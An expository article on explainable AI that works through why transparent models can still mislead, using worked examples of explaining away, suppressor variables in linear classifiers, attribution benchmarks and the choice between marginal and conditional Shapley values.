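# Why a transparent model may not yield an explanation: correlated inputs and explaining away

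## What explaining a model's output asks for

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research into how to explain a model's behaviour in terms that a person can use. A model is a rule that turns inputs into an output, and it is usually fitted to data. A lender's model turns an applicant's income and employment history into a credit score, and a medical model turns symptoms into a probability of disease. Some models are opaque, because a company keeps them secret or because they contain billions of numbers. Others are transparent, meaning that anyone with access can read every number and follow every step of the arithmetic. For simple purposes, this is often enough to explain the output. It may not be enough in two common situations, when the model's inputs carry information about one another and when several hidden causes could have produced the same observation.

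A person whose loan application fails wants to know which input was responsible for the output, and a doctor who sees a fever wants to know which unobserved condition was responsible for it. Both questions are about a single case, and a complete printout of the model may not be enough to answer either.

### Access, description and answer

Suppose a lender gives two points for every $10,000 of yearly income and one point for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone who reaches 15 points. Someone with access to this model's parameters has the two weights and the threshold. The first sentence of this paragraph completely describes how the model computes its output. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and three years in her job scores 11 and asks why the lender refused her.

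The answer depends on whom she compares herself with. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000, has four years in the job and scores 16, five points more than she does. Income accounts for four of those points and job tenure for one. Other people in her trade also score 16 on average, but they earn $40,000, the same as she does, and have eight years in the job. Compared with them, tenure accounts for all five points. Both calculations are correct, and the weights give no reason to prefer either comparison.

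Income and tenure are the model's features, its individual input variables. In an image model, a feature may be the brightness of one pixel. The "four points for income" is a feature attribution, a number for how much one feature contributed to an output or to the model's behaviour overall.

Researchers have not settled on names for these distinctions. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a review and framework paper, finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability and hold that a model with transparent workings can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that an interpretable model need not yield a valid explanation, and many use the two words interchangeably. Zhong proposes treating explanation as something one person gives another, so that whether the recipient has understood is an empirical question that making the model visible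 does not settle. Molnar's textbook chapter *Interpretability* uses "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms but keeps "explanation" for accounts of individual predictions, which is the sense the lender's applicant needs. *Position* (2026) draws much the same line between questions about a model's architecture or feature weights and questions about a particular decision, such as why the model made it for this input and how it would differ if the input had been different.

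### Models with a reputation for being explainable

The lender's model is linear: it multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. People call linear models explainable because each weight has a plain reading, namely the change in the output when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay where they are. An additive model keeps the sum but replaces each straight line with a curve,

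f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d),

so that extra income might count for a lot below $50,000 and for nothing above it. A reader can still plot the curves one at a time, since no feature's effect depends on the value of another.

A Bayesian network has a different appeal, because its diagram looks like the explanation a person would give anyway. The diagram joins variables with arrows, and each variable has a table that lists how probable its values are, given the values of the variables whose arrows point to it. *Probabilistic Inferences in Bayesian Networks* (2010) gives an example in which rain and a sprinkler both have arrows to a wet pavement. One can reason along the arrows, from rain to wetness, or against them, from wetness to rain.

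Being able to trace a model's path from input to output may not explain the output, though. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a decision tree, a flowchart of if-then tests, that has to separate points above the diagonal line y = x from points below it. Each test in an ordinary tree compares one feature with one threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and a good approximation needs many steps. The predictions may be accurate and all of them traceable, but the idea "y is larger than x" appears nowhere in the rules. According to the paper, the list of rules is only as informative to a human as the weights in a neural network.

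Explanations can also be hard to compute, even when a model's workings are fully accessible. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) analyses this difficulty for decision trees, rule lists and other such models. Some kinds of explanation take too much computation to be practical, while others have efficient algorithms under the right conditions.

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that labeling a model's variables does not make it interpretable. His example is a network in which the season influences both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the sidewalk, and wetness makes it slippery. Labels such as "rain" and "sprinkler" make the network look very easy to interpret, but they play no part in the mathematics. Replacing them with random strings would not change the model's content, and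 the same code could just as well describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. On Wentworth's account, interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world. Researchers make such a connection when they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. Someone who writes "tree" next to a node in a Bayesian network still has to check that the node tracks trees.

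One commenter under Wentworth's post accepted the point but thought the title too strong. The commenter argued that a model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters can fairly be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, though the difference between a trillion and a quadrillion hardly matters. That seems right. Wentworth's argument also has much more force for variables that nobody measured than for measured inputs. The label on a measured input rests on the measurement. For example, a column headed "income" holds incomes if whoever filled it in copied them from payslips. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes understandable features a main requirement, because a model's logic can't be understood unless its features are. The label on an unmeasured variable is a guess about what the variable stands for, and it can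 be wrong even if every calculation in the model is right.

### When an explanation tells its recipient something

An explanation can be perfectly correct and still useless. If the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because her score was 11, that is true, specific to her case and faithful to the model, and she is no wiser. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turned this observation into a definition. It starts from the set of all functions that the recipient thinks the model might be, for instance all decision trees with at most three levels of tests. Seeing the prediction for one person rules out the functions that would have given a different prediction. Seeing the explanation too may rule out more, namely those for which the same explanation method would have produced something else. Write F_predict for the set that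 survives the prediction and F_explain for the set that survives both. The explanation is informative if

R_n(F_explain) < R_n(F_predict),

where R_n is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the functions in a set can match random labels on n random data points. In plain words, the explanation must leave a less flexible set of candidates than the prediction alone did.

How much an explanation reveals depends heavily on what the recipient already knows about the model. If she knows that the model is linear, its gradient (the slope of the output in the direction of each feature) and one prediction determine the whole function. If she knows only that the model is differentiable, she can infer nothing from the gradient at one point about its behaviour elsewhere, because the function may bend arbitrarily sharply. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, a popular method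 that divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features. SHAP explanations are informative for trees of limited depth, given enough data points, and uninformative for trees of unlimited depth. They are uninformative even for additive models if the separate curves can be arbitrarily jagged trees. This is a little surprising, since for an additive model SHAP recovers exactly what each curve contributes at the applicant's own values.

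In one of their examples, the inputs depend on each other. Two features are always equal, so all the data lie on the diagonal of a square. The usual version of SHAP also evaluates the model at points off the diagonal, which never occur. For a class of functions that are constant on the cells of a grid and average zero on the data, one can change the function off the diagonal to produce a given SHAP explanation without changing any prediction on real data. The recipient therefore learns nothing from the explanation about how the model treats cases that do occur.

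These theorems concern what an ideal calculation could convey and leave out how people read explanations. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient. Their definition also suits a recipient who lacks access to the model. Someone who knows all the parameters has only one candidate left before she asks anything, so no explanation can count as informative to her, even though she may still not know which comparison to make or which cause to name. For recipients without that access, Günther and colleagues propose that a gradient explanation come with a guarantee that the gradient changes only slowly within a stated distance of the case being explained. This makes the explanation informative for functions with bounded slopes.

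A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), gives a practical example. A loan applicant learns that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000, so she plans to save for two years. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that being two years older will not matter. Neither assumption follows from the explanation, and with a complicated model either may be false. The paper proposes that the lender attach a card stating which changes keep the advice valid.

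### Correlated inputs and hidden causes

Two inputs are correlated, in the broad sense, when knowing one changes what to expect of the other. For example, if a man is two metres tall, we expect him to wear large shoes. Correlation is a property of the data and need not appear in the model. The lender's formula has no term that links income with tenure, but the two features are still correlated if people who stay longer in a job tend to earn more. Asking what income contributed "with tenure held fixed" may then mean asking about combinations of income and tenure that few people have. A model can also give weight to a feature that has no statistical association with the target, known as a suppressor variable, because it helps remove noise from another feature.

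The question about hidden causes needs a few more terms. A latent variable is a quantity in a probabilistic model that nobody observes and that one has to infer, such as a pupil's grasp of algebra behind her exam marks. Last night's rain is another, for somebody who slept through it and wakes to a wet street. Suppose it rains on three nights in ten, and that a cleaning lorry washes the street one night in seven, whatever the weather. Nothing else wets the street, and either of the two always does. The prior probability of rain, before the sleeper looks out of the window, is 0.3. The posterior is the probability after the observation, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

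P(rain | wet) = P(wet | rain) × P(rain) / P(wet) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

Of 70 nights, 21 are rainy, and the lorry comes on 7 of the 49 dry ones. The street is therefore wet on 28 of the 70 mornings, which gives the 0.4, and 21 of those 28 mornings followed rain.

The wet street is a collider, a variable that two or more others influence, so their arrows meet at it in the diagram. News of the lorry is not evidence about rain until somebody has seen that the street is wet.

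### Two coins and a bell

The smallest example of this effect uses two fair coins, A and B, and a bell that rings if at least one lands heads. The coins can land in four equally likely ways.

| Coin A | Coin B | Bell | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | rings | 1/4 |
| heads | tails | rings | 1/4 |
| tails | heads | rings | 1/4 |
| tails | tails | silent | 1/4 |

Before any observation, coin A is heads in two of the four rows, so the probability that it is heads is 1/2. When the bell rings, the last row is ruled out. A is heads in two of the remaining three, so the probability rises to 2/3. If someone then sees that coin B is heads, only the first and third rows remain. A is heads in one of them, so the probability returns to 1/2. If B had been tails, only the second row would have remained, and A would certainly be heads.

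The fall from 2/3 to 1/2 is explaining away: the probability of one cause of an observed effect drops when another cause is confirmed. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) writes it as

P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1) > P(C₁ = 1 | E = 1, C₂ = 1),

with C₁ and C₂ for the causes and E for the effect. The inequality holds here because either coin can ring the bell without the other, though with other kinds of cause, as Druzdzel (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, notes, confirming one can make another more likely. No influence passes between the coins. The bell was a reason to think better of A's chances, and B's heads takes that reason away. On the wet street, the sight of the lorry's tracks does the same to rain and brings its probability from 0.75 back to 0.3.

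This model is fully open to inspection, since it consists only of two probabilities and a rule for the bell. Still, given that the bell rang, the probability that A landed heads is 2/3 if nothing is known about B, 1/2 if B is known to be heads, and 1 if B is known to be tails. Reporting a separate figure for each coin doesn't remove this dependence. Two independent 2/3 chances of heads would imply a 1/9 probability that both coins are tails, which is impossible if the bell rang. Even when both coins are known to be heads and nothing is uncertain, the question of which coin rang the bell has no single answer, because either one alone would have been enough to ring it.

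## A linear classifier that relies on an uninformative input

Explaining away can also happen among the inputs of a predictive model, where it can lead an accurate model to rely on a feature that carries no information about the target, the quantity the model predicts. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples small enough to work out by hand.

In Example B, the simpler of the two, X₂ is independent of the target Y, and the other feature is

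X₁ = Y − X₂.

X₁ is a measurement of Y disturbed by X₂. Since X₁ + X₂ = Y, the best linear model gives each feature a weight of 1 and makes no errors. X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y, but someone who reads the weights as importance will conclude that the two features matter equally. X₂ is a suppressor variable, useful only for cancelling the disturbance in X₁. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, cite work on suppressors going back to 1941 and note that the definitions partly contradict one another. In Haufe and colleagues' usage, a suppressor must be uninformative on its own, as X₂ is.

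### Deriving the weights

Example A is a more realistic version, in which the noise does not cancel completely. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂,

where H₁ and H₂ are Gaussian noise, independent of Y, with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. Their covariance matrix Σ has s₁² and s₂² on the diagonal and c·s₁·s₂ in the other two places.

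When two Gaussian classes share a covariance matrix, the best classifier is linear, and its weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values in the two classes. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0) and only the first column of Σ⁻¹ matters. That column is proportional to (s₂², −c·s₁·s₂). Dividing by s₂² gives

w ∝ (1, −c·s₁/s₂).

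Given H₂, the best estimate of H₁ is (c·s₁/s₂)·H₂. The second weight makes the classifier subtract this estimate from X₁.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, s₁/s₂ is 1.265 and c·s₁/s₂ is 1.012, so the classifier classifies by the sign of X₁ − 1.012·X₂. Rescaling the weights so that their squares add up to 1 gives 0.70 for X₁ and −0.71 for X₂, so the weight of the uninformative feature, X₂, is slightly larger in magnitude.

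Using X₂ to estimate and subtract the noise reduces the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, which raises accuracy from about 87% with X₁ alone to about 97%. A classifier with only X₂ would be right half the time. The weight on X₂ can also be much larger than the weight on X₁. It would be 2.4 times as large if s₁ were three times s₂. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that trusting only the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem.

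### Why the uninformative input becomes informative

In Example B, Y and X₂ both influence X₁, so X₁ is a collider. In Example A, Y and the noise influence X₁, and X₂ measures that noise. In both examples, X₂ is independent of Y until we condition on X₁.

Example A shows how strong explaining away can be. Before any measurement, the probability that Y is +1 is 50%. Learning only that X₂ = 1 leaves it at 50%, while learning only that X₁ = 1 raises it to 92%. If we know that X₁ = 1 and then learn that X₂ = 1, the probability drops to 48%, because noise now explains the high reading about as well as the class does. The same thing happened to coin A when the second coin turned out to be heads, but here the effect and the competing cause are both inputs to the model.

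Martin and Haufe give a medical example and suggest the name "explain away effect" for what happens in it. A patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes but has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U,

where C is the carbohydrate intake at breakfast, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and U is noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes, and C averages 60 with a standard deviation of 25. Under these assumptions, a reading of 130 means an 18% probability of diabetes if nobody knows what the patient ate. If C was 20, the probability is 99%, and if C was 100, it is below 0.1%. A good model therefore lowers its estimate when breakfast was large. An attribution that reports this as a negative contribution from carbohydrates is easy to misread as evidence that a large breakfast protects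 against diabetes.

Haufe and colleagues use age and blood pressure as an example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but equally common at all ages. Baseline blood pressure depends on age, so the same reading may be ordinary in an old patient and worrying in a young one. An accurate model therefore has to use age to correct for the baseline. A doctor who sees age ranked among the most important features may wrongly conclude that the disease becomes more common with age. Or she may know that it doesn't and distrust a model that is working well.

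### The statistical association property

To rule out such misreadings, Wilming and his co-authors proposed a minimum requirement for attribution methods, which they call the statistical association property. A method has this property if

the method marks Xⱼ as important ⇒ Xⱼ is not independent of Y.

A method can satisfy the requirement even if it overlooks informative features, but not if it gives a score to an uninformative one.

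Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of feature attribution all presuppose this property. A researcher who looks for new risk factors in a model's attributions wants features related to the disease, and a suppressor would mislead her. A patient who wants to know what to change would gain nothing by changing a suppressor, since that might alter the prediction but not the disease. Developers have promoted LIME, a popular explanation method, with the example of a doctor who decides whether to trust a flu diagnosis by looking at the symptoms that contributed to it. Her judgement will be unreliable if the list can include features unrelated to flu.

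Most popular methods lack the property. Wilming and colleagues derived the outputs of a range of these methods for Example A. The table applies their results, or the equivalent calculation for a linear model, to the case above.

| Method | What it measures here | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | slope times the feature's value | 0.70·x₁ | −0.71·x₂ |
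| Marginal Shapley value | slope times distance from the feature's average | 0.70·x₁ | −0.71·x₂ |
| Pixel flipping | rise in squared error when the feature's weight is set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | rise in squared error when the feature's values are shuffled | 1.91 | 0.51 |

The first three rows contain the model's weights, alone or multiplied by the feature's value, so any feature with a nonzero weight gets a score. LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs at points sampled around the case, so it approximately recovers the weights when the original model is linear. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through a neural network, also reduces to the weights when the network is linear. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would flip the decision. They fail because the shortest route to the decision boundary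 changes each feature in proportion to its weight, and so changes X₂ slightly more than X₁. Conditional Shapley values take the correlation into account, but they also give X₂ a score because it becomes informative once X₁ is known.

A few methods do give X₂ exactly zero in this example. One is the M-plot, which shows the model's average output among real cases that share a given value of one feature. Among cases with X₂ = 1, for instance, X₁ is on average higher than usual by exactly the amount the classifier subtracts, so the average output is the same as for any other value of X₂.

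Reading a linear model's weights amounts to using the gradient method, so Haufe and colleagues conclude that models considered interpretable share the limitations of the methods that people apply to opaque ones. The classifier in Example A has two weights and no hidden parts. If the two features had been independent, each weight would have reflected separate evidence about Y. Because their noise is correlated, the second weight instead removes a disturbance, and one cannot tell from the weights alone which role it plays. Making the model sparse, so that most weights are zero, does not solve this problem, because a suppressor may be among the features that remain.

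Additive models have the same difficulty, since a feature's curve can slope steeply just to cancel noise in another feature. Lindborg, Schambach and colleagues also found that dependencies between features can severely impair the interpretation of additive models. To address this, they penalise correlations between the transformed features during training. The penalty may reduce accuracy where the correlation is useful. If it removed X₂ from the classifier in Example A, accuracy would fall back to 87%.

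### Deletion tests

One way to try to catch this problem is to test whether the explanations are faithful, meaning that they agree with the model's behaviour. The most common test is to delete or scramble the features that a method ranks highly and see whether the model gets worse. If it does, the features were important and the method passes.

X₂ passes this test easily. Setting its weight to zero lowers the classifier's accuracy from 97% to 87%. Shuffling its values among the cases lowers accuracy further, to about 81%, because the classifier then subtracts noise that belongs to a different case. Some researchers prefer to retrain the model after removing a feature so that it can adapt, but the best classifier on X₁ alone also reaches only 87%. These tests therefore make a method that gives X₂ a high score look more faithful than one that gives it zero.

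A deletion test and an attribution method such as permutation importance do nearly the same thing. Both change one feature while leaving the others alone, which breaks the correlation that made X₂ useful. The test can show that the model relies on X₂, but neither the test nor its agreement with the attribution method is evidence of whether X₂ is related to Y.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Because deletion tests can't settle the question, researchers have built artificial data where they know which features are related to the target. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) used 100 generated datasets, each with 1,000 images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes was a blob in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. A distractor, unrelated to the class, appeared in the upper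 left and upper right corners, and correlated noise covered the whole image. Anything that a method highlighted in the right half was therefore a false positive, although a classifier could use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left.

They trained linear classifiers at five signal strengths and scored each attribution method by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen signal pixel gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen non-signal pixel. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Although the classifiers were almost always right at the highest signal strength, LIME and permutation importance levelled off at around 0.6, while SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Permutation importance and relevance propagation gave much less importance to the lower left corner, which contained only signal,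 than to the upper right, which contained only the distractor. Four methods came close to 1, including the Pattern method and its neural-network version, PatternNet.

Pattern's success is less impressive than it looks because the benchmark defines the right answer as association with the target, which is exactly what Pattern estimates. The other methods' poor scores are more informative because they show that the effect in the two-feature example persists with 64 features and finite data. Wilming and colleagues do not claim that the numbers hold elsewhere, and they say the extent of the problem in practice is hard to estimate.

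Later benchmarks use non-linear problems. XAI-TRIS uses 64 × 64 images of tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from Tetris, on a noisy background. In one version, the noise is independent from pixel to pixel. In the other, the designers smooth the noise, so a background pixel carries information about the noise in a nearby pixel of the shape and becomes a suppressor. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for such comparisons, reports that attribution methods highlight these background pixels and perform worse as a result.

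However, suppression may not be the main reason attribution methods highlight the wrong parts of an image. *Feature salience* (2026) describes an experiment with translucent watermarks on photographs. In one training set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a watermark, so it was a useful clue. In another, half of each had one, and in a third, none did. The methods gave significant importance to watermarks in the test images whichever set the network was trained on. They gave much less when the experimenters changed the encoding so that bright areas had small numerical values instead of large ones. *Feature salience* concludes that visual prominence drives the scores more than anything the network has learned. If so, some of the false positives in image benchmarks would occur without any suppressors, and correcting for correlated noise would not remove them.

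### Pattern and its extensions

The Pattern method, which Haufe and other researchers introduced in 2014 for brain imaging data, starts from a fitted linear model and replaces each weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's output:

aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X)), or a = Σₓw for all the features at once,

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features. Some versions also divide by the variance of the output, which changes only the scale. The weights describe how to recover the target from the features, and the pattern describes how the features vary with the recovered target.

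In Example A, X₂ has a covariance of 0.506 with X₁ and a variance of 0.5. Its covariance with the output is therefore 0.703 × 0.506 − 0.711 × 0.5, which is zero. The same calculation for X₁ gives 0.91. The covariance for X₂ is zero because the classifier subtracts exactly the right amount of noise. A model trained on too little data, or pushed towards small weights during training, may subtract less. If the weight on X₂ were −0.5 instead of −0.711, some of the noise would remain in the output, and X₂ would have a pattern value of about 0.11.

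Clark and colleagues extend the idea to additive models with a method called PatternGAM. They compute the covariance between each feature's curve and the model's total output before conversion to a probability. Since curves can have arbitrary scales, they also refit each curve to the target on its own, with a logistic regression that can rescale or flip it. The curve of a pure suppressor becomes flat. In a model of hospital mortality, the method identified some features that had a clear curve but no association with mortality, some that the model used in the opposite direction to their association, and some that predicted mortality on their own but were hardly used by the full model. These cases can't be told apart from the ordinary curves alone. Clark and colleagues report significant improvements over popular attribution methods on XAI-TRIS, using an error measure that does not penalise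 a method for missing informative pixels.

PatternLocal, introduced in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025), is a version for explaining single predictions of non-linear models. It starts with a linear approximation of the model around the case, for example from LIME. It then takes real data, weights points near the case more heavily, and computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output.

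Their small example has three features,

x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d,

where s₁, s₂ and d are independent, and the class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), in which d cancels. At a point where s₁ = 1 and s₂ = −1, the slopes in the three directions are proportional to −1, 1 and 2, so the suppressor x₃ has the largest. But x₃ has covariance σ² with x₁, −σ² with x₂ and σ² with itself, where σ² is the variance of d. Its covariance with the approximation is therefore −σ² − σ² + 2σ² = 0.

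This derivation uses covariances from the whole dataset, so it applies only if the neighbourhood is wide. In a very small, round neighbourhood, the points scatter almost equally in every direction, so the features are nearly uncorrelated and the method returns roughly the original slopes. A user has to choose a neighbourhood small enough for the linear approximation to be good but large enough to capture the correlations. In Gjølbye and colleagues' simulation, the average score of x₃ was almost zero.

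On XAI-TRIS, PatternLocal clearly beat other attribution methods in the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate on smoothed noise, two simple edge-detection filters, which don't use the model, did as well or better. The filters failed in examples from a second dataset, brain scans with artificial lesions. These lesions lack sharp edges, and PatternLocal's highlights matched them better. The researchers had tuned every method's settings to bring its explanations close to the known answers, which someone with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near the case, and it works best if the inputs are aligned, as standardised medical images are.

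All these corrections have difficulty with features that are informative only in combination. In an example from Martin and Haufe, X₁ and X₂ are independent, each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = X₁·X₂. Neither feature alone is informative about Y, but together they determine it. Any method that scores features one at a time gives both a score of zero, and the statistical association property, taken literally, requires this. PatternLocal avoids that result in its three-feature example only because x₁ is associated with the class in the neighbourhood of a particular case. Over the whole dataset, x₁ is independent of the class, like the suppressor x₃.

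One can't tell which kind of feature X₂ is from the data alone, without knowing how the data were generated. Suppose instead that Y and X₂ are the independent coin flips and that X₂ scrambles a measurement of Y, so that X₁ = Y·X₂. The possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as before, and so is the best model. But X₂ is now a nuisance that the model removes, whereas before it was half of the cause of Y.

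### What it means to use a feature

There is a good case for giving X₂ a score. The classifier in Example A uses X₂ in the sense that changing its value changes the output and can flip the decision. An attribution meant to describe the model should show that. In their benchmark paper, Wilming and colleagues distinguish features that influence a model from features related to the target, and they accept that identifying the former may be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues mention developers who want to know which inputs a model uses so that they can drop the rest.

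Relying on a suppressor is also risky. Suppose a hospital adopts the classifier from Example A, but its equipment produces noise with the same variances and no correlation between the two features. Accuracy falls to 81%, below the 87% the hospital would get from X₁ alone. An engineer who had seen only the Pattern scores, with a zero for X₂, would have had no warning of this drop.

Haufe and colleagues reply that even "use" is ambiguous. In Example B, editing the recorded value of X₂ changes the output by the same amount. But if X₂ rises by one in the world, X₁ falls by one and the output does not change. The model's output is statistically independent of X₂, so it is odd to say that the model bases its decisions on X₂.

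The −0.71 seems to be a correct description of the model's formula, and a false positive only as an answer to a question about Y. The statistical association property tests attributions as answers to questions about Y. The case for applying it to all attributions depends on how people read them, and there is less evidence about that. Wilming and colleagues believe people assume that a highlighted feature is related to the target, but their experiments tested methods, not readers. As a practical compromise, they suggest reporting the features that a conventional method highlights and that also have a demonstrable association with the target. This would exclude suppressors, but also the two inputs in the product example.

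The distinction matters most when the feature is a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity. Suppose a hiring test understates the ability of non-native speakers by five points, and an accurate model adds them back. The model therefore has a non-zero weight on native language. Deleting that weight would make the model less accurate and treat non-native speakers worse. A regulator who sees only the weight can't distinguish this model from one that gives the same five points to applicants whose ability the test measured correctly.

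## One prediction, two correlated inputs and two sets of Shapley values

A suppressor variable changes a model's output even though it carries no information about the target. A feature can also carry information about the output without the model using it. Shapley values, a very common form of feature attribution, may give such a feature none of the credit or almost half of it, depending on how one fills in the features treated as unknown.

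The idea comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 how the members of a team could fairly divide what they earned together. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. One starts with no features known, reveals them one at a time and notes how much the output changes at each step. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. With p features, and with v(S) for the output when only the features in the set S are known, the formula is

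φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain feature j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, list the four properties, or axioms, that single out this formula:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.
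- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if v is a weighted sum of several value functions, the Shapley values are the same weighted sum.

Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties. But his proof takes the value function v as given. Most models can't run with some of their inputs missing, so somebody has to decide what the output is when only some features are known.

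There are two main choices. The marginal value function keeps the known features at their values and draws the others from their overall distribution:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].

The conditional value function draws the others from their distribution given the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) add the simpler option of replacing every unknown feature with a fixed reference value, such as its average. They note that the marginal and conditional value functions are equal if the features are independent.

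### A model that uses one of two thermometers

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side. Their readings, x₁ and x₂, are in standard units and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The model f(x) = x₁ outputs the first reading and does not use the second. Today both thermometers read 1, so the output is 1.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
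|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.9 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. The marginal calculation draws x₁ from its overall distribution, whose average is 0. The conditional calculation draws x₁ only from cases where the second thermometer reads 1, and in those cases the first reads 0.9 on average.

Two features can be revealed in two orders, so each Shapley value is an average of two changes. The marginal values are

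φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
φ₂ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0

and the conditional values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.9) = 0.55
φ₂ = ½(0.9 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.45.

Each pair adds up to the output of 1. The marginal pair measures how the output depends on the model's inputs. Entering a different second reading would not change the output, so x₂ gets zero. The conditional pair measures how much each reading helps someone guess the output. A person who sees only the second thermometer can guess 0.9, but if they have already seen the first, the second adds nothing. x₂ gets the average of these two contributions, which is half of 0.9.

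Assigning 0.45 to x₂, which the model doesn't use, doesn't break the dummy axiom, because the axiom applies to the value function v, not to the model f. Under the conditional value function, learning x₂ changes v from 0 to 0.9, so x₂ is not a dummy. The axioms therefore don't determine which pair of Shapley values is right.

Conditional values can look odd in individual cases. If the first thermometer reads 0 and the second reads 1, the output is 0, which is its average. Both marginal values are 0, but the conditional values are −0.45 for the first thermometer and 0.45 for the second, because the second reading raises the expected output to 0.9 and the first brings it back down.

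It also helps to compare f with two other models, one that outputs the average of the readings and one that outputs only the second. These are their Shapley values when both thermometers read 1:

| Model | Marginal (φ₁, φ₂) | Conditional (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| x₂ | (0, 1) | (0.45, 0.55) |

Anyone who wants to know which thermometer they can unplug needs the marginal values, because the conditional values are nearly the same for all three models. But the marginal values can swap completely if retraining moves the weight from one thermometer to the other, even though the models give similar outputs on real data.

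### True to the model or true to the data

Much of the argument over which value function to use dates from around 2020. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favoured marginal values and treated a known feature as an input set by hand. Gnasso (2026) explains in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that this gives marginal values a causal meaning, because they describe the effect of intervening on the inputs of the prediction function. On this view, an input with no effect on the output should get a value of zero.

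Aas, Jullum and Løland wanted explanations to respect the dependence between features, so they estimated the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones. Frye and colleagues also supported conditional values and warned against running a model on impossible inputs. Chen and colleagues described the choice as between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, use the same distinction to sort existing methods and add that a conditional method is only as true to the data as its estimate of the distribution.

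Sundararajan and Najmi pointed out that many different Shapley values were in use. A method's name may not show which one it computes. Olsen and Christensen use the conditional expectation and credit the convention to Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017. Yet according to Gnasso, recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular version of SHAP for tree-based models, use the marginal value function by default. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist that includes reporting the value function along with the scores.

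Gnasso, who works on conditional values, holds that the two kinds of Shapley value estimate different quantities and does not claim that conditional values are always better. The thermometer example supports this view, because 0 and 0.45 are both correct values for the second reading. Someone who knows only that "the SHAP value" is 0.45 can't tell whether the model uses that reading.

### Combinations that never occur

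Marginal values have a drawback that doesn't appear with a model as simple as f. Consider a model g that also outputs x₁, but adds 10 whenever x₁ exceeds x₂ by more than 2. With a correlation of 0.9, this happens about four times in a million. Training data would almost never contain such a case, so they give little reason to prefer f to g, and a flexible model may behave in many different ways on such inputs.

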